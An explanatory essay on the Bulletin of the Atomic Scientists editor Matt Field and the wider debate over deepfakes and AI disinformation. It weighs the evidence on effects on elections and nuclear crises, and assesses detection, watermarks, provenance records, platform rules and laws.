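# Matt Field's reporting on deepfakes and AI-driven disinformation for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

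## Who is Matt Field, and what kind of reporting is this?

Matt Field is a journalist and editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit American magazine about human-made dangers from science and technology, especially nuclear weapons. He has covered deepfakes there, which are video, audio or images made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. He has also covered the wider use of artificial intelligence (AI) to deliberately spread falsehoods.

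The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' short online biography, *Matt Field*, lists him as an associate editor. He was previously a news producer for Japanese public television, covering presidential campaigns, Congress and the White House. He has also written for print publications on the East Coast and in the Midwest, and has a master's degree in journalism from Northwestern University. Nothing in that career is technical, so on a question such as whether software can spot a fake, he, like most reporters, has to find experts and decide whom to believe.

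"Associate editor" may no longer be Field's working title. The Bulletin called him its biosecurity editor in newsletters from April 2023 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) and January 2026 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Biosecurity means protection against dangerous germs, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or a weapon. Both titles could be right, one as his rank and the other as his beat, or the biography could be out of date. Either way, AI fakery has probably not been his main job since at least spring 2023. Other journalists share his name, so the Bulletin byline is the safest way to recognise his work.

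### Why a magazine about nuclear weapons covers disinformation

The Bulletin turned 80 on December 10, 2025 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Its founders were scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb and wanted the public to understand what they had built. Most people know the magazine for its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight on the magazine's birthday and stands at 85 now. The magazine's coverage has widened over the years, and its website has sections for nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies and biosecurity (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What's new at the Bulletin*).

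The magazine has no separate section for disinformation, which means false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. It covers the subject on the grounds that disinformation makes the other dangers worse. Dan Drollette (2026) made that argument in *Introduction*, which opened the March 2026 issue under a headline that calls disinformation a "multiplier of existential threat". He writes that trickery is ancient, and his first example is the Trojan horse. But he thinks it is new for fakes to look and sound so realistic, and for anyone to be able to produce so many at short notice. He expects AI to make this worse, until nobody can sort true from false in time for it to matter.

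In a nuclear crisis, governments watch each other for signs of intent and may have very little time to interpret them. Herbert Lin, an analyst who has sat on the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, wrote the issue's main article on this, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. As Drollette summarises it, Lin sets out three hypothetical scenarios in which AI shapes what leaders perceive, contaminates intelligence and muddles the signals that nuclear-armed countries send one another. Analysts have more to read and less time to read it. In the article itself, Lin adds that large language models (the software behind chatbots) require far less expertise than older methods of producing false content, so more people and groups can try.

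Lin's scenarios are invented, so the issue's historical case is stronger evidence. Polina Sinovets writes about October 2022, when Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. She argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to push the allegation and justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, while 20,000 to 30,000 of his troops were trying to withdraw across the Dnipro River. If she is right, disinformation came close to playing a part in a nuclear decision. It is much harder to tell what the deepfakes added, because a government can make a false allegation at a press conference without AI.

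Lin has also made a stronger claim than the "multiplier" one. GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* reports on an earlier Bulletin article in which he called information warfare "an existential threat in its own right", because self-government cannot survive the loss of logic, truth and reality. More recently, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that, even if nobody lies, AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. A reader can accept the "multiplier" claim, that disinformation worsens other dangers, without accepting either of the others.

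The magazine covers more than nuclear war. *What happens when seeing is no longer believing* (2025), an article in its 2025 volume, describes a threat to public debate as people increasingly choose information they already agree with and realistic fakes of events that never happened become easy to make. The March 2026 issue has a piece by Lisa Fazio on health misinformation from the top of the US government. Disinformation is also part of a biosecurity editor's work. The Bulletin's *Disinformation watch* describes how one of the magazine's stories, about vaccines that could spread by themselves, suddenly began to draw thousands of views a day, months after publication. The editors considered producing more on the topic, then found out that the new readers were anti-vaccine campaigners who were using the story as propaganda.

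### What he wrote, what he filmed and what he edited

Field's name appears on three sorts of work at the Bulletin, and only two of them are his own.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Multimedia* page credits Field with two videos, *The new fake news fighters* and *Project Dragonfly: Google climbs the Great Firewall*. The second concerns Google's damaged reputation as a force for good. They are listed directly above recordings from the magazine's 2018 annual dinner, which suggests that he made them in 2018 or soon after. His interest in disinformation therefore goes back at least that far, when few non-specialists had heard of deepfakes. The phrase "fake news" also dates the first title. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan had already refused to use it in the Shorenstein Center's *Information Disorder*, a report that many researchers adopted as a guide to the subject. They thought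 the phrase was far too crude for the range of things it covered, and they objected that politicians had begun to apply it to any news organisation whose coverage they disliked.

Three Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listings don't give a firm count of Field's articles on synthetic media, the general name for AI-generated content, because none of their headings separates it out. One listing has three of his articles under Disruptive Technologies, one of them also labeled Opinion and another Biosecurity. A second has one under Technology and Security, as well as a piece he wrote with his colleague Thomas Gaulkin. The third, headed "dead hand" after a Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike even if the country's leaders were dead, has an article of his under both Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons, so he has also written about AI unrelated to fakes. Other articles of his don't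 mention AI in their titles, such as his work on the treaty against biological weapons. His work on disinformation starts in about 2018, and by April 2023 he had the biosecurity job.

A program that counted Field's articles by searching the site for his name would get the wrong number, because he also edits other people's work. In September 2026, the Bulletin published *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article by Steph Guerra (2026). The visible byline is Guerra's, but the page's metadata for search engines and social networks lists Matt Field under "Written by." Another entry in the same metadata lists Guerra as the author and Field as the editor.

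Other pages have the same error. The hidden data for the article by Slovic and Lin lists their editor, François Diaz-Maurin, as the writer, and the data for *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) lists its editor, Sarah Starkey. The publishing software probably fills in the name of whichever staff member put the page online. The data for *The Bulletin to be awarded the Miwon Peace Prize* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists John Pope as both writer and editor and names no separate author, so it can't settle who wrote the text.

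The mistake would matter because anyone who relied on the hidden data would attribute Guerra's argument to Field. Guerra argues that scientists have shown AI can help produce new viruses, and that governments should build several layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become clearly feasible. An editor typically accepts, questions, cuts and checks a piece, so one can conclude that Field thought the argument worth printing. Opinion editors often publish pieces they disagree with, so one can't conclude that he agrees with it.

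### How to find a reporter's view

Field's opinion is hard to find even in the articles he wrote himself, because news reporters rarely write "I think", but some of the choices he makes as a reporter reveal it.

The April 2023 newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarises an article by Field about fighters who had seized Sudan's main public health laboratory, which held samples of polio and cholera. The World Health Organization warned of a biological hazard, and the headline attributes the warning to it. A reporter's judgment often shows most in framing, and here Field chose to add that war had endangered laboratories before, which makes the event look like part of a pattern.

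Headlines are worse evidence of Field's views, partly because at many publications somebody else writes them. The January 2026 newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has the headline "The United States isn't prepared for another pandemic", which sounds like a conclusion. But according to the text below it, Field had interviewed the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm about whether the country was prepared, and the answers in that interview are Osterholm's. A headline phrased as a question is even weaker evidence. *Can a 1975 bioweapons ban handle today's biothreats?* (Field, 2023) invites doubt about the treaty without committing Field to a position.

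If a reporter goes back for years to experts who fear a technology, and seldom calls those who are unworried by it, that pattern is useful evidence of what he finds credible. His choice of experts in a single article is poor evidence, because it may only reflect who was available.

Field's explicit judgments, where there are any, are the best evidence of what he thinks. An example from another outlet shows how to tell a reporter's judgment from a source's. In March 2022 a fake video appeared in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. Fortune (2022) called the effort "sophomoric" in its own words, then quoted John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, who said that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky had been able to answer it quickly. The two assessments agree, but only the first is the reporter's. The same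 distinction applies to Field's work, and his article labeled Opinion should count for more than any of his news stories as a guide to his views.

### The terms

The Zelensky video is a standard example of a deepfake. Deepfakes are a kind of *synthetic media*, meaning any text, image, sound or video that AI has generated wholly or partly, whether or not anyone means to deceive. At an intelligence committee hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), members saw four faces of people who did not exist. Those pictures were synthetic media but not deepfakes in the sense used here, because they did not attribute words or actions to a real person.

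A deepfake doesn't have to be disinformation. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech* concerns a film in which Richard Nixon appears to announce that the Apollo 11 astronauts have died on the Moon. The film's makers wanted to show what the technology could do, and they said openly that it was fake. *Disinformation* depends on intent to deceive, and it doesn't require AI. The dirty-bomb allegation of 2022 was disinformation whether or not it came with a video. Someone who believed the allegation and passed it on was spreading *misinformation*, which is false information shared without intent to deceive.

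A *cheapfake* is a misleading clip made without AI, by slowing, cutting or mislabelling real footage. In a clip that circulated during the 2020 US presidential campaign, Joe Biden appeared to be wearing a hidden wire on the debate stage, but it was a crease in his shirt. Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger used this example in *Meme Warfare* (2021), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, to argue that crude fakes and plain misdescription could have far more effect than deepfakes, which they thought had not influenced that election. By 2021, then, the Bulletin was also publishing people who thought the alarm about deepfakes was misplaced.

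*Voice cloning* is the use of AI to generate new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of it. It makes audio deepfakes possible, and these can be delivered by telephone. The law firm Steptoe, citing US intelligence assessments, notes that Chinese actors have used both audio and video deepfakes, especially on TikTok, to exploit divisions in American society.

The last term, the *liar's dividend*, is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. One of the scenarios at the 2019 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives was a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. In the reverse case, a candidate really does take a bribe, somebody films it, and the candidate says the film is a deepfake. The more fakes the public has heard about, the better this excuse works. On a Lawfare podcast in March 2024, a speaker pointed out that the common advice to believe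 nothing you see makes the problem worse.

There is some evidence that people do doubt real footage for this reason. The Kyiv Independent reported on a study in which Twomey and his colleagues read more than 4,800 Twitter posts about deepfakes from the first seven months of 2022. Most of what they found about the war in Ukraine was unhealthy scepticism, with people losing trust in footage of the war generally. Because the researchers only read posts about deepfakes, the study cannot show how common such doubt was among other people who watched the war.

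## How serious did his articles judge the threat to be, and what has happened since?

The listings of Field's work don't show how serious he thought deepfakes were, or whether he changed his mind. They also don't show whether he wrote about the best-known cases, such as the slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi in 2019, the Zelensky surrender video of 2022 or the robocall in Joe Biden's voice in 2024. The title of his video on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists multimedia page, *The new fake news fighters*, suggests he thought the people fighting false content were worth filming, but not how worried he was. The judgments below are other people's, though the Bulletin published some of them.

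It is hard to compare Field's assessment of the threat with what has happened since. Warnings about deepfakes tend not to separate how common fakes are from whether people believe them or whether they change votes, and fakes can be everywhere without deciding elections.

### Crude fakes and good ones

Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger published their sceptical article in the Bulletin in May 2021, six months after a US presidential election that many people had expected deepfakes to disrupt. They began with a headline from the year before, "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy", and replied that deepfakes had not shaped the election or, up to then, any major world event. They wanted people who build defences to worry about popular fakes instead of perfect ones.

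The Pelosi clip is probably the best evidence for their view. Somebody slowed down real footage of Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk. It was a cheapfake that anyone with ordinary editing software could have made, but it still spread widely. Viewers who already disliked her had little reason to examine it closely, and a more sophisticated fake might not have convinced any more of them.

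Tim Hwang, who co-wrote the article under that 2020 headline, took a more measured view in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He asked why anyone running a disinformation campaign would use deepfakes when cruder fakes sometimes work equally well. He expected crude deepfakes to become easier to misuse as the tools became ordinary products, but thought the greater threat over time would come from technically skilled groups that tailor their deepfakes. His view is compatible with what Yankoski and his colleagues said about 2020. They disagree about the future, and specifically about whether better quality makes a fake more effective or an audience that wants to believe will accept almost anything.

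The Zelensky video was an early but weak test. Northeastern University's *Deepfakes and fake news pose a growing threat to democracy, experts warn* describes a stilted figure whose head moved while his body stayed largely still. The video included a call to surrender and a claim that Zelensky had already fled Kyiv. Hackers got it broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24, which was more impressive than the fake itself. Its failure is weak evidence of what a convincing fake would do, especially because Zelensky was able to answer it quickly. A good fake of a leader whom nobody could reach for a few hours would be a much harder test.

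The Biden robocall was better targeted. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. A telephone call is harder to rebut than a public post because other people can't see it and reply. Biden won the primary anyway, but his win doesn't show how many people the calls kept at home. The robocall could also work more easily than most propaganda because it only had to mislead Biden's supporters about a practical matter for a couple of days, without changing anyone's opinion of him.

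The 2021 argument assumed that a propagandist has to choose between popular fakes and good ones, and this is the part that has aged worst. In *Remember that ‘drunk Pelosi’ video?*, Kennedy compares the Pelosi clip with later AI fakes. In one, on TikTok, Donald Trump appeared to endorse a far-right candidate in Poland. In another, which had ties to Russia, Kamala Harris appeared to say during the 2024 campaign that Trump refused to "die with dignity". Kennedy quotes Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, as saying that before AI a propagandist could have quality, from human troll farms, or scale, from bots, and can now have both.

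She is right about production, but by "scale" she means the number of fakes that someone can make. Attention is still scarce, so making more videos doesn't guarantee more viewers. Yankoski and his colleagues could therefore be wrong about the trade-off and still be right to care most about what becomes popular.

### How common fakes are, and who believes them

Fakes do seem to have become very common. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. That estimate depends heavily on what he counts as fake. An AI-generated video of a dancing cat is synthetic media, but hardly anyone would call it disinformation. Even if the figure is right, people may not believe the fakes they see.

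Surveys of public concern don't settle the matter either. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of respondents worried that people would use AI to make fake content. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86 percent had significant or extreme concerns about AI's role in spreading false information. But people are poor judges of how easily others can be fooled. They tend to think that propaganda and misinformation influence others much more than themselves, which psychologists call the "third-person effect". Nearly everybody could therefore worry about deepfakes even if few people fall for them.

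The evidence that AI can persuade people who do read its output is stronger. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already write propaganda articles that made American readers more likely to agree with the propagandists' claims. The articles were more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the model's instructions or picked out its best work. This is strong evidence against the idea that machine-made propaganda is too clumsy to work. But the researchers gave the articles to readers in a survey experiment. A real propagandist has to find readers first, and the effect has to last until election day.

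### Whether fakes change votes

The elections of 2023 and 2024 were a much larger test than 2020. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote, and generative AI was cheap and widely available. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that the 2024 US presidential election "was supposed to be" the first AI election, and that experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. Simon and Altay quote one forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

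The feared effect on elections didn't happen. Simon and Altay conclude that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results, and that older influences mattered much more, including politicians' willingness to lie and break norms. They had already expressed scepticism in print in 2023, before most of these elections, so they have a position to defend, but their prediction also held up.

Much of their argument comes from research on persuasion that has nothing to do with AI. More than $15 billion went into the 2024 US election cycle, and $1.35 billion went on online campaign ads with Google and Meta alone. Yet the measured effects of this kind of spending are tiny:

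- Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, and the average was zero again.
- Aggarwal and colleagues ran an eight-month advertising campaign on social media, aimed at 2 million persuadable voters. They found differences in turnout that were real but much smaller than commentators often assume.
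- Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for people in an experiment during the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or how favourably people saw the candidates.

Ordinary advertising isn't much more powerful. A meta-analysis of consumer brands found that a one percent increase in advertising typically raised sales by about a tenth of a percent, and that the effect was shrinking.

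Voters come to an election with loyalties that they often formed early in life, and they interpret new information in light of them. Learning something new does change their beliefs, but usually only slightly and rarely for long. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars to spend on advertisements can barely move voters, one can infer that a deepfake competing for the same attention is unlikely to do much more.

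Research on fact-checking suggests the same. Fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If removing a false belief doesn't change a person's vote, adding one may often not change it either. A deepfake could therefore fool many people and still change almost no votes, which is the strongest reason to assess effects on belief and voting separately.

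This evidence is persuasive against the prediction of an AI apocalypse but weaker against more modest claims. Voters know that an advertisement comes from one side and discount it accordingly, whereas a deepfake is presented as a record of real events. None of the advertising experiments tested how voters react to a convincing fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. Research on how hard it is to change political opinions is also of little help in judging the robocall, a lie that told people to stay at home. And an effect that is trivial across a whole country could matter in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

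National elections also have no control group for measuring the effect of deepfakes. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* states that deepfakes were present in the 2024 US election, from attempted voter suppression to campaigns that cast doubt on the outcome, but acknowledges that their effect on the result is difficult to quantify. It still treats them as a warning for future elections. Their presence is a reasonable ground for caution but isn't evidence of a large effect, and after so many elections, the people who predicted one should be able to point to a clear example.

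The improvement in AI since 2024 doesn't by itself make the paper obsolete. Simon and Altay's main reasons concern voters and their limited attention, which haven't changed nearly as fast as video generators. More realistic fakes would undermine the argument only if a lack of realism had been the main thing that limited the influence of fakes, and the Pelosi clip suggests that it wasn't.

Simon and Altay consider only elections in broadly democratic countries, which is a more important limit for a magazine concerned with nuclear war. Their reassurance depends on large numbers of voters having settled loyalties and months to hear other information. The nuclear crises that Herbert Lin worries about in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists involve a few leaders and very little time. A fake that would have no effect over a six-month campaign might greatly affect a decision made in ten minutes.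 There is far less evidence about that risk, and thankfully no series of nuclear crises to learn from, so the sceptics' success with elections offers little reassurance about Lin's worry.

Simon and Altay also try to explain why so many people got 2024 wrong. The causes they list include self-serving claims by industry, academics and experts, and the competition for attention. Experts on deepfakes have usually chosen the subject because they think it matters, and a frightening forecast makes a better story than a dull one. A journalist can quote these experts accurately and still give readers an exaggerated picture. The experts' interest doesn't make their forecasts false, but it is a good reason for reporters to interview people who study voters too.

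They think exaggerating the threat can draw attention away from older threats to elections, such as intimidation of election officials and rules that stop people from voting, and may itself reduce trust in democracy.

### The 2026 midterms

By the next American campaign, some of the most prominent fakes came from people who made no attempt to hide. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in January a White House account posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota, doctored to darken her skin and add tears to her face. On the other side, activists opposed to the immigration agency ICE shared pictures in which AI had supposedly "unmasked" its officers. Because AI invents the hidden facial features, such a picture could lead people to the wrong person, which is a serious harm regardless of whether it changes anyone's vote.

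The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, in which he appeared to read out his own social media posts from years earlier. The video was labeled "AI Generated" in tiny text. The posts were Talarico's, and only the performance was fake. A viewer who missed the label would wrongly believe he had recorded the video, but might still learn what he had once written.

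The American Prospect argues that the risks from AI fakes have grown while public objections have become less of a deterrent. These examples support the second point better than the first. They show political actors willing to publish fakes under their own names, which fits Simon and Altay's view that politicians' conduct matters more than the technology, but they don't show how many people the fakes deceived.

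In October 2026 a different video made a false accusation against Talarico, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated it. This is a newer problem than realistic faces or voices. A person who watches a dubious video can notice that it looks wrong or comes from an unfamiliar account. Those clues disappear when a chatbot or search tool repeats the accusation in its own neutral prose, and the person may have gone to the tool precisely to check whether the story was true. The quality of the fake also matters less, because the chatbot's sentence looks the same whether the video was crude or perfect. Despite their scepticism, Simon and Altay had mentioned the growing use of chatbots for searches and news as a concern, because it could affect how well informed people are. The Talarico case shows that a false claim can spread this way, but not how many voters saw it there, believed it and voted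 differently as a result.

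## Which countermeasures did his articles describe, and how well do they work now?

It isn't clear whether Field has written an article mainly about a countermeasure to deepfakes. His biography on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' site lists no articles, and the title of his video *The new fake news fighters* doesn't show what methods those people use. The judgments below are therefore other people's.

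The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published two different approaches to countering fakes. In 2021, Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger called for AI tools to detect them, as long as the tools concentrate on popular ones. *What happens when seeing is no longer believing* (2025) instead recommends "age-old approaches grounded in reputation", with help from modern technology. Detection software has to keep up with every new way of making fakes. A system for certifying real footage doesn't, but it only works if people use it and trust whoever does the certifying.

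### Detection

Some filters look for copies of known pictures instead of judging whether a picture is real. PhotoDNA, which Hany Farid helped to develop, computes a compact fingerprint of each uploaded picture and compares it with the fingerprints of abusive pictures that people have already identified. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting the Threat of Deepfakes in Politics* describes such systems as extremely effective for traditional photographs but inadequate now that anyone can generate a new image in an instant. A new image has no fingerprint on file, but matching is still useful once a fake has spread, because a platform that has identified one copy can find the others.

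Researchers use classifiers to catch fakes that nobody has seen before. They collect many real and fake videos, label each one, and train a neural network to score how likely each video is to be fake. Training adjusts the network slightly whenever a score is wrong, until the scores match the labels fairly well. Nobody has to specify what to look for, so the network can use any quirk that separates real videos from fake ones. For example, image generators were bad at drawing hands for a long time, and a classifier could use that flaw to detect fakes.

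Most deepfake detectors work this way, according to a computer science paper quoted in Jacobsen's *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability* (2024). But the network learns only the quirks that appear in its training examples. A new generator may draw hands correctly but make some other mistake that wasn't in those examples.

Facebook, now Meta, launched its Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019. By Meta's count, 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The raw data consisted of 38.5 days of video featuring more than 3,500 actors, whom Facebook had paid and who had agreed to let it manipulate their likenesses. Meta (2020) lists eight algorithms that altered their faces. The best model was right about 83 percent of the time on the contest's public test videos. The winner was right about 65 percent of the time on a hidden set of unfamiliar videos, where random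 guessing would have scored 50 percent.

Those scores are too old to show how well today's detectors work, since both the training data and the fakes have improved greatly. *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, a Scientific American interview with Farid, notes in its introduction that convincing imitation once took time, skill and specialised tools, but that people can now produce it on demand. The drop from 83 to 65 is still relevant, because a detector's score on familiar fakes is a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones. Companies selling detectors will prefer to advertise the higher score.

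A detector can also help forgers. In a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, one neural network produces pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones, and the first improves by learning to fool the second. Anyone with a copy of a good detector can use it as the second network. Keeping the detector secret makes this harder, but then outsiders can't check how well it works. UMBC's *Federal Legislation* describes a US law that requires the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content. It also requires NIST, the national standards agency, to support work on ways to measure and examine what generative adversarial networks produce.

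### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 1,000 are deepfakes. Its detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real videos, so it flags 950 fakes and 49,950 real videos. Only about 2 percent of the flagged videos are fake, so a flag alone doesn't prove that a video is a deepfake.

The detector's quality is the same in every row of this table. Only the number of fakes changes:

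| Fakes per million videos | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | about 2% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

If half of widely viewed online content is fake, as Farid estimates according to CBS News, the bottom row looks reassuring for a platform that wants to find AI-made content. But a platform looking for disinformation is still near the top row if most of that content is harmless, because a detector that correctly identifies it as AI-made finds little that anyone needs to act on.

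The platform could raise the detector's threshold for flagging a video. If the detector then flagged only 0.1 percent of real videos and caught 70 percent of fakes, it would flag 700 of the 1,000 fakes and 999 real videos. That is far better, though most flags would still be wrong and 300 fakes would get through.

False alarms can also mostly affect one group of people. Jacobsen cites research by Liang and colleagues at Stanford University, who found that detectors of AI-written text consistently mistake writing by non-native English speakers for AI output. With video, a false alarm could do the most damage when a real recording shows a politician doing something wrong, because it would add to the liar's dividend by giving the politician seemingly independent technical support for calling the recording fake.

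This is a good argument for the 2021 proposal to concentrate on popular fakes. If only 1,000 of the million videos reach a large audience, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag at most 50 real videos, which a small team of human reviewers could clear in a day. The drawback is that a video has to spread before anyone checks it. The approach would also have missed the Biden robocall, which reached voters by telephone without having to become popular on a platform.

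Some deepfakes are made to deceive a single person. Daukantas's *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes* describes a fraud that Hong Kong police reported in early 2024. A finance worker joined a video call with several company officials, including the chief financial officer, who asked for a transfer of millions of dollars. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the company lost $25 million. A detector would have had to work on live, compressed video before the worker sent the money. Calling the chief financial officer on a known number would probably have been a better defence, because it works however convincing the fake is.

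### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of these problems because the generator's maker plants the evidence. As the software produces a picture, it alters the pixels according to a secret pattern. The changes are too small for a viewer to notice, but they are spread across the whole picture, so a program that has the pattern can test whether it is present more strongly than chance would explain. Sound can be watermarked in a similar way. For text, the software can slightly favour certain words, and a program then checks whether those words appear too often.

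If the checker finds a strong watermark, the picture very probably came from that company's generator. If it finds none, the picture could be a real photograph, but it could also come from a generator that adds no watermark, or one that adds another company's watermark, which this checker can't read. Someone may also have damaged the watermark by cropping, compressing or redrawing the picture. The absence of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a picture is real, and an "all clear" message from a checker would be seriously misleading.

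Watermarks also depend on users' cooperation. A propagandist who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off, and the people most likely to leave it on are those with nothing to hide, such as advertisers. Watermarks are therefore weak against a competent intelligence service, but they are still useful for reducing confusion about ordinary synthetic media and for catching the many careless liars.

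### Provenance records

When a photographer takes a picture, the camera starts a provenance record by computing a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. The camera then uses a secret key to sign the hash, along with details such as the time and the device. To check the record, software computes the hash again from the file, compares it with the signed one, and uses a matching public key to confirm who signed it. Editing programs can add a signed entry for each change, so viewers can see the file's history.

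The mathematics is very strong, so if the check succeeds, either the file is exactly what the signer signed or somebody has got hold of the secret key. But a picture with a valid signature can still mislead, because a photographer can stage a scene or use a camera with a signing key to photograph a deepfake on a screen.

Provenance records also don't help much with mislabelling. The footage in which Joe Biden seemed to be wearing a wire was genuine, and only its description was false. With a provenance record, it would have passed every check. If Yankoski and his colleagues are right that such cases matter more than deepfakes, provenance records don't address the larger part of the problem.

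A missing provenance record is almost no evidence that footage is fake as long as most genuine footage lacks one too. Many phones don't sign their pictures, and a screenshot of a signed photograph loses the record. If signing became normal, a missing record would be more suspicious. That would help expose fakes, but a politician could also unfairly dismiss a protester's genuine video because it came from an old phone. Provenance records therefore reduce the liar's dividend for signed footage but could increase it for unsigned footage.

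*What happens when seeing is no longer believing* is right to emphasise reputation, because a signature identifies who is vouching for a recording, but the viewer still has to decide whether to trust them. The article also warns that people increasingly choose information they agree with, which is a problem for its own solution. Someone who trusts only partisan outlets will accept a partisan outlet's signature and ignore a careful newspaper's.

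The approach looks more promising for the nuclear crises that worry the Bulletin's other contributors, because there are few governments, they can exchange keys years in advance, and checking a signature takes well under a second. A check could establish that a video of a president announcing an attack didn't come from that president's office, but not whether a real announcement was a bluff.

### Platform rules

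Early platform rules depended heavily on how a video was made. MIT's *What can we do as a society?* describes steps Facebook, Twitter and Reddit took to ban maliciously manipulated media and build software to detect it. Then, in February 2020, Donald Trump shared a clip that made Nancy Pelosi appear to tear up his speech while he was honouring guests, when she had actually torn it up after he finished. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook and Twitter both said the clip broke none of their existing policies. Facebook's rule covered only misleading videos that used AI, and this clip was made with ordinary editing.

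A rule based on how a video was made is easier to apply, because the platform doesn't have to decide which political claims are true. But a cheapfake deceives viewers no less than a deepfake does, and a propagandist can comply with the rule by using older software. One of Fortune's interviewees pointed out that a president no longer needs a media outlet to distribute such a clip. If the platform allows it, there may be no editor to stop it.

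In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, called its manipulated-media rule incoherent in a case about a video of Biden that had been altered without AI. That April, Meta announced that it would rely mainly on labels and stop removing videos solely because they broke the rule. Labels interfere less with speech than removal does, and they let people discuss a fake that is already in the news. How much they help is uncertain, and CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a policy primer, lists their effect among the questions that need more research. The Republican deepfake of James Talarico carried the words "AI Generated" in tiny text, and a label that few people notice can satisfy a rule while informing few viewers.

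Labels and removals also apply to a particular file, so they don't stop its claims from spreading without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes another Talarico video as Russia-linked. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the false accusation in that video, and a watermark on it would not have helped someone who read only the chatbot's answer.

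### Laws against political deepfakes

American states began to legislate on deepfakes before there was much agreement about what to prohibit. Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) reported that Virginia had extended its ban on sharing nude pictures without consent to include digitally altered ones. A similar bill in New York had stalled for more than a year because Hollywood studios considered it too broad. Texas and California were also considering bills.

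According to MIT's summary, California's AB 730, from late 2019, prohibited distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate with "actual malice" in order to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. In American law, actual malice means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. This protects a person who shares a fake by honest mistake, but it makes a case hard to prove, and a court may not decide it until long after the vote.

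A later California law, AB 2839, went further, but a federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, had sued the state in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech, especially about politics, and a government that wants to restrict it has to show that a milder measure wouldn't work. The judge thought people could answer a misleading video with more speech. He also objected to the law's label for parody, which at the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

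Answering a fake with more speech worked for Volodymyr Zelensky, who had the world's attention and could reply quickly. It helps much less when a candidate for local office discovers a convincing fake on the morning of the election. A narrow law against lies about when, where or whether to vote would probably be easier to defend than a general law against deceptive videos, because it would not restrict satire or political argument.

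### Laws against abuse and impersonation

The most substantial federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with sexual abuse. Deepfakes first spread as nonconsensual sexual imagery, as Scientific American notes. The act makes it a crime to publish such imagery, including AI forgeries, and according to UMBC it requires platforms to remove reported content within 48 hours. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so that requirement has applied only since May 2026.

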